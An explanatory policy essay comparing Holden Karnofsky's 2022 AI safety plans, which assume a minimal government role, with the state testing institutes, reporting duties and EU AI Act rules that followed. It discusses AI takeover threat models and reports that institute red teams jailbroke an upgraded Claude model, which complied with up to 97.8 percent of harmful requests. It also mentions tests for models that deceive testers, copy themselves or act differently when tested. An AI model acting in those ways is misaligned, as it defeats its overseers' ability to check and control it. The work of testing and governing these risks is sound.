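# Government involvement in frontier AI safety compared with the minimal state role assumed in 2022

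## What AI safety plans of 2022 assumed about government, and how to test it

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risks include misuse, such as using a model to help build weapons or break into computer networks, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. If the system is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it. A small number of companies build frontier models, and in 2022 those companies decided how thoroughly to test each one, how long to hold it back and whether to release it at all.

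Governments have become more involved in AI safety since 2022. They began founding institutes to test models in 2023, the European Union and California passed laws, and in 2026 the United States government intervened over individual models. Much of the planning for very advanced AI predates these changes. Some of the most detailed plans are in a series of posts that Holden Karnofsky began in August 2022, when he helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. (He now works at Anthropic, which builds frontier models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.) The posts mostly advise an imaginary AI company, which makes the main decisions while governments stay mostly in the background. Whether the advice still applies when governments play a larger role depends on what Karnofsky assumed about them. He stated only some of these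 assumptions, so the rest have to be inferred.

### Planning as if it happened soon

*AI strategy nearcasting* (Karnofsky, 2022) proposed answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world much like that of 2022. Transformative AI means AI that can speed up science and technology enough to change the world radically. Planning for it was difficult because an action that helps under one theory of how things will go can do harm under another, and in 2022 nobody could say how many decades away the technology was. Karnofsky took the word "nearcast" from nowcasting, which means estimating who would win an election if it were held today. That is easier than predicting the real result months ahead.

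He saw a few benefits, all of which he called speculative. A nearcast gives people a concrete starting point for asking how the real future might differ. It also focuses attention on scenarios where transformative AI comes early, which would leave the least time to think once events began. People could also repeat the exercise every so often and see how the conclusions changed.

The imaginary company, Magma, comes from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, by Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's story, Magma trains one very powerful model by "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people approve or reject the model's work on a wide range of difficult tasks until it becomes very good at earning approval. Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with only the obvious precautions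 and this training method kept working at larger scale. Karnofsky kept the company and the training method, but assumed Magma was careful and asked what it should do.

His scenario has a handful of premises:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within about a year, and they have not done so yet.
- Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a competitor deploying a similar and less safe one in the meantime.
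- The rest of the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses, but economic growth is still below 30 percent a year, the level that Karnofsky treats as explosive, and researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model.

Magma then faces two dangers. It may cause a catastrophe by deploying a system that turns out to have dangerous aims, which Karnofsky calls "action risk". If it holds back, somebody less careful may cause one instead ("inaction risk"). Without the 6 to 24 months, Magma could do little except race or give up.

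Karnofsky suggests that Magma might have those months because it is well ahead in money, algorithms and talent, or because its nearest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Both explanations concern other companies. He does not consider that a government could lengthen the window with a law that makes everybody wait, or shorten it by pressing Magma to hurry.

### A premise is not a forecast

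Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight, so marking him down for each mismatch between this scenario and the years that followed would misread his method. He named a likely error in his own nearcast. It described a world that had changed little but was a year away from transformative AI, which implied that extremely fast change was about to begin, and he thought the real transition would be more gradual. Cotra also said that the story was not her main expectation. She thought it more likely that many specialised models would improve over years of use, with no clear line between training one and deploying the next.

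A premise can still cause problems if the conclusions depend on it. Suppose a plan calls for a company to test its model privately for a year before release. This works if the company controls the release date, but the company needs a different plan, or at least a longer one, if a regulator controls the date or an official may demand access to the model in the first week. The test should therefore measure how much of the advice depends on governments staying uninvolved.

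Critics also doubted the method. One reader complained that the name "nearcasting" gave it undeserved credibility by association with nowcasting, which, unlike nearcasting, has a track record and quick feedback. Karnofsky had already conceded much of this, writing that the results deserved far less trust than good natural science. He argued that more attempts still seemed worthwhile because so few people analysed such scenarios.

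Other planners have since made the opposite assumption about government. Daniel Kokotajlo, describing a later plan on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said that the plan simply assumes the government does what it recommends. He defended this as a way to check a policy in detail, since many ambitious plans fail once somebody works through how they would play out. Neither this assumption nor the earlier one of a distant government is a prediction, and both leave out a government that acts early, on its own ideas, and changes its mind.

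### The three phases

Karnofsky's third post in the series, from September 2022, is about when to build and release powerful AI, given doubts about its safety and about how close others are to building it. He calls this the deployment problem. He adds a second invented actor, IAIA, an "International AI Agency" whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. Karnofsky deliberately leaves open whether it is a private nonprofit, an agency under a treaty, or something in between.

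A nonprofit IAIA could inspect a company only with the company's permission, while a treaty agency or regulator could require access. For most of the post, Karnofsky imagines something in between, an expert body whose main strength is its reputation, so governments normally follow its recommendations. He suggests that a legislature might authorise officials in advance to act on them quickly. He also assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent, mean well and trust each other, and admits that this is a rosy setup.

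Phase 1 is the period before anyone has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, tightens its security, seeks deals with competitors and shares findings that make everyone safer. IAIA tries to learn the state of every major project and how close each is to something dangerous. It presses companies to take enough precautions through public criticism and through endorsements that help them recruit staff or obtain computing power. If it has the authority, it can also impose penalties and shutdowns. Governments do little themselves in this phase and matter mainly as the source of any legal authority IAIA has.

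Phase 2 begins when Magma has an aligned, transformative system but less careful actors may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma now uses its AI defensively, offering products that find and repair security holes, searching data for traces of misaligned systems, and improving its own models so that the safe ones stay ahead. IAIA might require any system above a given capability to do as well in alignment tests as the best known techniques would allow. Governments have a larger role than in Phase 1, both as partners in deploying defensive AI and because their own computer systems need the repairs. Karnofsky also suggests that a state might get access to the most useful products only if it lets IAIA monitor, and potentially shut down, AI projects on its territory.

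All this may fail if attack is so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems can do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones, or if the careless projects have more resources. Karnofsky lists what he calls drastic measures for this case, which can also arise in Phase 1. IAIA would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development around the world, if necessary by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. Magma would argue for the same thing, though Karnofsky expects Magma to have less influence than an effective IAIA.

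Phase 3 starts once the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere. The remaining danger comes from people, including some governments, who might use advanced AI to seize power and entrench themselves. Magma might then support a coalition that it considers beneficial, and IAIA might broker an agreement about who governs what. Karnofsky treats a gentler outcome as equally possible, in which several powerful governments mostly respect each other's borders. By default, his plan leaves existing governments in charge of their current populations.

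So governments do more as the story goes on. They do least in Phase 1, when Magma has to decide on testing, delay and release while it still cannot trust its own system.

### The advice to Magma

Stripped of the scenario, Karnofsky's recommendations to the company come to seven:

- Magma should put far more work into alignment than commercial success requires, and spend its months of delay on training and testing systems until it has good reason to trust them.
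- It should protect its models against thieves, including state hackers, and contain its own systems while it cannot yet trust them.
- It should make deals with other AI companies, up to and including mergers, so that none of them feels forced to race.
- It should produce public goods, such as evidence about how real the danger is and methods that help others to reduce it.
- It should share information selectively, giving safety findings to almost everyone, sensitive findings to cautious actors only, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to nobody who might misuse them.
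- Once it has safe and powerful systems, it should deploy them protectively, to make the world harder for dangerous AI to damage.
- If nothing else can stop a catastrophe, it should urge governments to take drastic measures.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the technical side of the alignment work. Magma would try to reward its models accurately, so that they do not learn to fool their supervisors. It would also search for unusual inputs that bring out bad behaviour, and use AI systems to check one another. None of this needs a government, and Karnofsky gives governments no part in the testing.

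Deals such as a merger or an agreement to slow down, however, are the kind of thing competition law exists to examine. Karnofsky (2022) warned in *Racing through a minefield* that companies would have to design such cooperation well to avoid breaking antitrust rules. The law in 2022 was therefore already an obstacle to Magma following this advice.

In the same post he sketched how binding rules might come about, with companies writing the first rules and governments adopting them later. Researchers would develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy anything that failed them. Staff and investors would press newer companies to promise the same. Eventually, regulations and enforceable treaties would include similar principles, and states would monitor for violators at home and abroad.

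### What Karnofsky wrote about governments, and what he left unstated

In Karnofsky's account, governments help to deploy defensive AI, monitor dangerous projects and, in the worst case, suppress those projects by force. He also wrote that governments might one day have to regulate the use of AI heavily.

However, Karnofsky wanted governments to wait before regulating AI. In the September post he argued that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, but said he would not yet push for an actual regulatory body. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense, and that nobody yet knew enough to write good ones. He also feared that officials would focus on beating other countries to powerful AI and think too little about a danger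 that all countries share.

His suggestions to governments were therefore modest. He thought governments should avoid premature action, including more research into making AI more capable. They should hire and train people who understand the risks, build relationships with the leading companies, and gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. They could pay for alignment research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, which together spent over $10 billion a year. His firmest suggestion was that governments might help AI companies protect their models, and perhaps even enforce good security.

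Except in the variant where IAIA is a regulator with legal power to close a project, Magma never applies for a licence, hands its model to a state laboratory, or receives an order to stop or hurry. This suggests a premise, called the minimal-state assumption here, that the company rather than a government decides how to test a frontier model, how long to delay it and when to release it. The premise is inferred from the scenario. Karnofsky never put it in those words, and it does not hold in the variant with a regulator.

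On a more charitable reading, he assumed nothing about government and was only simplifying. He explained that he concentrated on Magma and IAIA to keep the discussion concrete, and that readers could mostly work out what other actors should do from the advice to those two. That is partly fair, but a government's role is hard to work out from a company's, because a regulator can fine companies and doesn't lose a competitive lead by waiting. The advice that governments should hold off also fits the simplification closely, so the simplification looks like more than a way to keep the discussion concrete.

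At least one early reader was surprised at any suggestion that governments should not pay more attention to AI. In a comment on *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), Sam Ward agreed with almost all of the analysis. But Ward argued that the technology industry's habit of playing down government, while useful against rules that would stifle harmless products, was poorly suited to very powerful AI.

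Safety plans continued to center on a company. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan, again uses a developer called Magma. It recommends scaling up AI capabilities aggressively and spending most safety resources on preparation until AI has sped up AI software research by a factor of about three. After that point, one possible aim is a long coordinated pause.

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann examined the assumptions more closely in a commentary on the alignment post. They summarized Magma's plan as aligning its own AI, stopping other people's misaligned AI, and then deploying. In their alternative, Magma would help other careful developers align their systems, and the leading companies would agree in writing to deploy whichever company's system turned out to be the most aligned. Magma might also use its test results to persuade policymakers that AI companies needed strict regulation.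 Lifland and Siegmann suspected that Karnofsky would not object to any of this. Still, their version changes Magma's purpose, since a competitor's system may end up being deployed instead of its own.

They supported the idea with a toy model. The alignment of a company's system is a random number, distributed evenly within 0.5 of the effort the company puts in. Company 1 puts in an effort of 1, so its system's alignment falls between 0.5 and 1.5. Company 2 puts in 0.75, so its system's alignment falls between 0.25 and 1.25. The value of the future is the square of the alignment of whichever system is decisive, so a small increase in alignment adds a lot of value. Before any testing, the expected value with company 2's system is the average of the squares between 0.25 and 1.25, or about 0.65.

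Company 1 now tests its own system, and the test halves its uncertainty. If the result is below roughly 0.8, it should prefer company 2's system, even though company 1 tried harder on safety. The chance of this is about 30 percent. This figure depends on invented numbers, but the argument assumes only that luck plays some part in alignment and that tests are somewhat informative, and both are easy to believe.

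The model does not specify who would make company 1 stand aside. That company has spent more and may be about to make a lot of money, and Lifland and Siegmann expected that the prestige of deploying would be hard to resist. A contract between competitors might hold it to the bargain, if antitrust law allowed it. A government with the power to test models and stop them could enforce the bargain more directly.

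They also doubted the window of 6 to 24 months. They suggested that Magma may have more than two years if companies can cooperate, and less than six months if companies compete and spy on one another, so the values in between could be unlikely. One of their questions for further research was how the strategy would change if Magma were a government instead of a company. Even granting all of Karnofsky's premises, Lifland put the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, and Siegmann put it at 56 percent.

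### Five measures and three grades

Saying that governments are "more involved" than in 2022 is true and not very informative. An office that receives a company's test results and an office that can forbid a release are both involved, and they mean quite different things for Magma. Five measures separate the main ways in which a government can matter:

- Government knowledge of models, which exists when a public body learns what a company is training, or what a new model can do, from more than the company's public announcements.
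- Testing before release, which exists when a government body, or an outside tester that the government requires, examines a model before customers get it.
- Legal duties on developers, such as a duty to assess risks, publish a safety plan or report accidents.
- Power to stop a model, which covers orders to delay a release, withdraw a model or end a training run.
- Direction of research or development, which exists when a government steers what a company investigates or builds, as opposed to setting conditions on the result.

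Each measure gets one of three grades. "None" means no such arrangement exists. "By consent" means the company takes part but may refuse. "By compulsion" means a law or order requires it to take part.

Pre-deployment testing here means testing by an outside body before a model's release. A company's own tests do not count, because they leave both the knowledge and the decision with the company, as Karnofsky did. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for a standard language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

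Lawmakers like this number because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An article in Lawfare argued that models trained with much more compute than any earlier one are likely enough to have dangerous capabilities to justify regulating them in particular. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A better training method can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model.

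A grade covers only arrangements that are in force, concern AI models, and exist for reasons of safety or security. A bill does not count until it becomes law, and tax law, which would otherwise count as a legal duty, is excluded. Broad emergency powers over industry count once a government applies them to AI. If a company agrees to an arrangement under the threat of losing government contracts, the grade is still "by consent", with the threat noted alongside, because the company keeps its legal right to refuse.

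Some grades of involvement contradict the minimal-state assumption more than others. A government can know everything about a model, even by compelling disclosure, and still leave every decision to the company. Compulsory testing takes away some of the company's control over its timetable. A power to stop a model contradicts the assumption outright, at least for the models it covers. The grades do not measure quality, since an experienced laboratory that tests by consent may find out more than an official who collects compulsory forms.

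### The baseline in August 2022

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all get "none" on all five measures for the month when Karnofsky published the first nearcasting posts. The table gives the grades and the nearest thing to an exception in each case.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | None | None | None; the proposed AI Act included a register of high-risk systems |
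| Testing before release | None; a draft voluntary framework encouraged companies to test | None | None; the proposed AI Act included checks before sale, mostly by the provider itself |
| Legal duties on developers | None; a bill in Congress would have required impact assessments | None; the government proposed principles without a statute | None; the proposed AI Act attached duties to high-risk uses |
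| Power to stop a model | None; regulators could order deletion over misuse of data | None; ministers could block takeovers of AI companies | None; regulators could ban unlawful use of personal data |
| Direction of research or development | None; public research grants | None; public research grants | None; public research grants |

In the United States, Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinated federal research and placed no safety duties on private developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting a voluntary framework for companies to manage AI risks. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in February 2022, would have required companies to assess automated systems used to make important decisions about people, such as those on loans or jobs. It did not pass, and it was not written with frontier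 models in mind.

A British government policy paper of July 2022 proposed that existing regulators each apply a set of common principles to AI in their own fields. Ministers did not intend to put the principles into law at first. The only related binding power came from the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, which let ministers block or undo the purchase of an AI company on security grounds. The Act did not limit what a developer could train or release while its owners stayed the same.

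The European Union is the hardest case to grade. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with detailed duties and fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and anyone planning in August 2022 could read the text. The grade is still "none" because the Act was under negotiation and the Commission's version based its duties on a system's purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a company could have released one without meeting most of those duties. Member states had begun to discuss rules for general-purpose AI in the Council, but had not agreed on any.

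Regulators already had some power to stop a model in 2022, so one could call "none" too harsh, but that power depended on where the data came from and how the company handled it. The US Federal Trade Commission had forced companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Under European data protection law, a national authority can ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority used that power against OpenAI in the spring of 2023, after which ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about a month. These powers would not have stopped a model that was trained on lawfully obtained data but could help design a pathogen, which is the kind of model Karnofsky's plan is about.

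In August 2022, the minimal-state assumption was a fair description of the law, and planners who wanted to assume a world like their own had little reason to include a regulator. But export controls were beginning to make the description less accurate. On 31 August, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. On 7 October, the Commerce Department issued much broader rules. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed one to support advanced chip production there.

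The export controls were compulsory, motivated by national security, and aimed at the ability to train large models. They do not change the American grades, because they put no condition on what a developer in the United States could train or release. Their effect on Magma would have been indirect. Karnofsky attributed the company's 6 to 24 months of safe delay to its own advantages or its competitors' caution. If Magma was American and its nearest competitor Chinese, some of those months now depended on export officials in Washington.

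## Safety institutes and voluntary testing agreements, 2023 and 2024

The export controls of October 2022 covered chips, but governments began asking to see the models themselves after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

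### The White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged internal and external security testing of their systems before release (Hogan Lovells, *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*). The testing would be red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the subjects of this testing as misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks.

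The promises were not binding, and as JD Supra noted, they applied only to models more powerful than the best then in existence. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models without testing them again.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, made some disclosure compulsory. Under section 4.2, a company had to report to the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company had to describe the training, its protections against theft, who held the model weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

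The order's threshold for general-purpose models was about 300 times the training compute of GPT-3 and roughly five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the order was written for the next generation of models.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, so Biden needed an existing statute to make the duty binding. He used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Section 4.2 relied on the government's power under the Act to demand information from companies about industries that matter to defence. The section required companies to hand over their test results, but not to let a government laboratory run the tests or to hold back a model that did badly.

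The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but Biden left office before the department finalized it.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed the order, Sunak opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China did not attend that session or join the agreement on testing, according to the Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*.

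It is hard to say what the companies had agreed to, because the UK government described the agreement in two different ways. In its press release, the UK government (2023) said governments had "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs". A week later a minister told Parliament that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called this a game changer, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. A company that hired a private tester would keep the first promise but break the second. Neither promise was enforceable, and the vagueness probably contributed to the later argument over whether companies had kept their word.

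### The two institutes

Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the British AI Safety Institute on 2 November that year. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed the money. It also gave the institute priority access to public supercomputers.

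Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technology department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Within a year, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

The safety institutes were meant to test advanced systems, research safety, and pass information between companies, governments and others. The founding paper listed four things to test: whether a model could help someone do harm, how it might affect society, how well its safeguards held, and whether people could lose control of it, for example because it deceived them or copied itself.

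The UK government said it did this testing inside the state mainly because outsiders could not verify the companies' own results and because tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge. It also noted that competition law limits what companies can tell one another, and suggested that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. Such an intermediary would have made it easier for Magma to share its safety findings with competitors.

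The founding paper stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models also depended on the companies. They had promised access to the taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. This arrangement is close to the weaker versions of IAIA, and it fits Karnofsky's advice that governments should build expertise before they write rules.

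The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up under the executive order and it launched in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). On 29 August the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

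Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums of understanding and not legally binding. A company could ignore suggestions it disliked.

### One joint test in detail

Under the agreements, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. In November they published the full method and results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They said they had access for "a limited period" before release but did not give the number of days.

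Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Before running the full set, staff tried the model on practice tasks, reviewed the results by hand, and fixed faults in their own prompts and software that might have made it look weaker than it was. They compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every model took every test.

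In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

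The cyber tasks came from or resembled "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The model had ten attempts at each task, and the institutes counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. This scoring is reasonable because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded and try again if it hasn't. However, it can give an unreliable model a high score. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

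| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US: 40 public competition challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber, UK: 29 tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| Cyber, UK: 14 tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| AI development, US: 9 machine learning problems (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering, UK | 66% | 64% |
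| General reasoning, UK | 47% | 35% |

Most of these gaps mean little. The difference between 32.5 and 35 percent on the American cyber challenges is one task (13 versus 14), and the gap on the apprentice tasks is also one task. The nine-point lead in machine learning was not statistically significant. The absolute scores are more informative. The upgraded model solved none of the American challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and none of the three British tasks meant for experienced professionals or above.

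US AISI tested the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did clearly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as they did on tables. When it could use software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

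The clearest result was that the safeguards performed badly. UK AISI reused unchanged an attack it had designed for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the upgraded model complied with 77.8 percent of the harmful requests in one public set at the first attempt and 97.8 percent within five attempts. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. US AISI also got the model to comply with most harmful requests, using variants of publicly available methods. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public AI systems.

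The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model. The release was defensible because the model's hacking skills were so limited. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, and would have been even if the model had been much more dangerous.

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release. The institutes had covered a narrow set of risks in a short time, and they expected users to find better ways to get results from the model and bypass its safeguards. They had also spent much less on running the model than a human would have cost for the same work, so an attacker with more money might get more out of it. The American biology test covered ordinary research but not knowledge of biological weapons. The British cyber tests left out writing malicious code, tricking people into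 giving access, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December and covered three areas but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45 percent of the same 40 American challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read the transcripts, help that a private tester would struggle to get. However, the institutes tested an earlier version of o1 than customers received, which lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using tools.

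These scores are now out of date. In 2026 the British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Consent leaves the decision with the company

In May 2024, before either joint test, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that this kind of testing was close to meaningless. It compared the testing with the regulation of medicines, where a regulator can keep a drug off the market. The AI Safety Institute could neither block a model nor attach conditions to its release.

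The objection also applies to the steps before the final decision, because when testing is voluntary, the company decides whether to hand over a model, which version to hand over, and how much the testers can see. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the access it had requested to their latest models before release. Testers who got access could usually only send prompts and read the replies, without seeing the training data. A developer could also show them one version and sell another. The o1 test showed that the two versions can differ without bad faith, because the model may not be finished when the testers need it.

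The same month, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint. Their statement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its justification. The MPs qualified the complaint with "if true", and the technology department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models it had been promised, according to *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It is therefore uncertain how many companies had refused.

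At least one developer did cooperate soon afterwards, and in June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the access was probably shallow and that testers could miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques.

The government replied to the committee in January 2025, after a change of ruling party. It accepted the case for legislation, planned to put the institute on a statutory footing and was still working on access agreements, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. In October 2025 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had tested more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That count leaves out any models the institute asked for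 but did not get. When an MP asked about access to particular companies' models, Narayan declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The best defence of the institutes is that they were not meant to approve models. In its founding paper for the British institute, the government promised better-informed decisions and early warning of the worst risks, and voluntary testing can provide both. A company may also be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot block its release. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

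Voluntary testing works as long as the company and the testers want roughly the same thing. When they don't, the company can refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in September 2026 with its Claude Mythos 5.1 model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to define unacceptable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Karnofsky had sketched almost exactly this approach in 2023, with company promises coming first and laws later. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promises but said that regulation would have to follow. Until it did, each company would judge for itself whether its models' risks were acceptable.

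### The British institute in 2026

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star. Its American counterpart, which the Trump administration had also renamed, was due to receive about $10 million that year.

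The institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It also studies whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make every other result less trustworthy. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

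The institute still has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. When asked in May 2026 how the government ensured responsible AI development, Narayan named the institute, a wider private AI assurance industry, and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Point-of-use regulation applies to whoever uses an AI system, such as a bank or a hospital, and not to the developer of the underlying model.

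### The five measures at the end of 2024

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | By compulsion above 10²⁶ operations; otherwise by consent | By consent | None |
| Testing before release | By consent | By consent | None |
| Legal duties on developers | By compulsion, but only a duty to report | None | None; the AI Act was law, but its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply |
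| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |
| Direction of research or development | None | None | None |

Both American grades of "by compulsion" come from the same reporting duty. It belongs in both rows because it gave officials information and put a legal obligation on developers, though one could object to counting a single rule twice. Few if any models on the market at the end of 2024 had passed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the duty mattered mostly for companies' plans and for models still in training.

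The British grades are lower, even though the British institute was larger and had started earlier, because companies in Britain could refuse any request. The American duty was legally stronger, but it rested on an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

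## The European Union's AI Act: legal duties for the largest models

The European Union put its rules in a statute, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which a new leader cannot revoke on their first day in office. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It places safety duties on companies that offer the largest models in Europe, including American companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

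### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council*, a legal commentary, attributes their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed that the law should cover such models but left the details for the Commission to settle. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put specific duties in the Act itself.

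Binding rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as the French developer Mistral. Negotiators compromised that December by requiring paperwork from every provider of a general-purpose model and imposing safety duties only on providers of the largest ones. Companies could still use codes to show that they were obeying the law.

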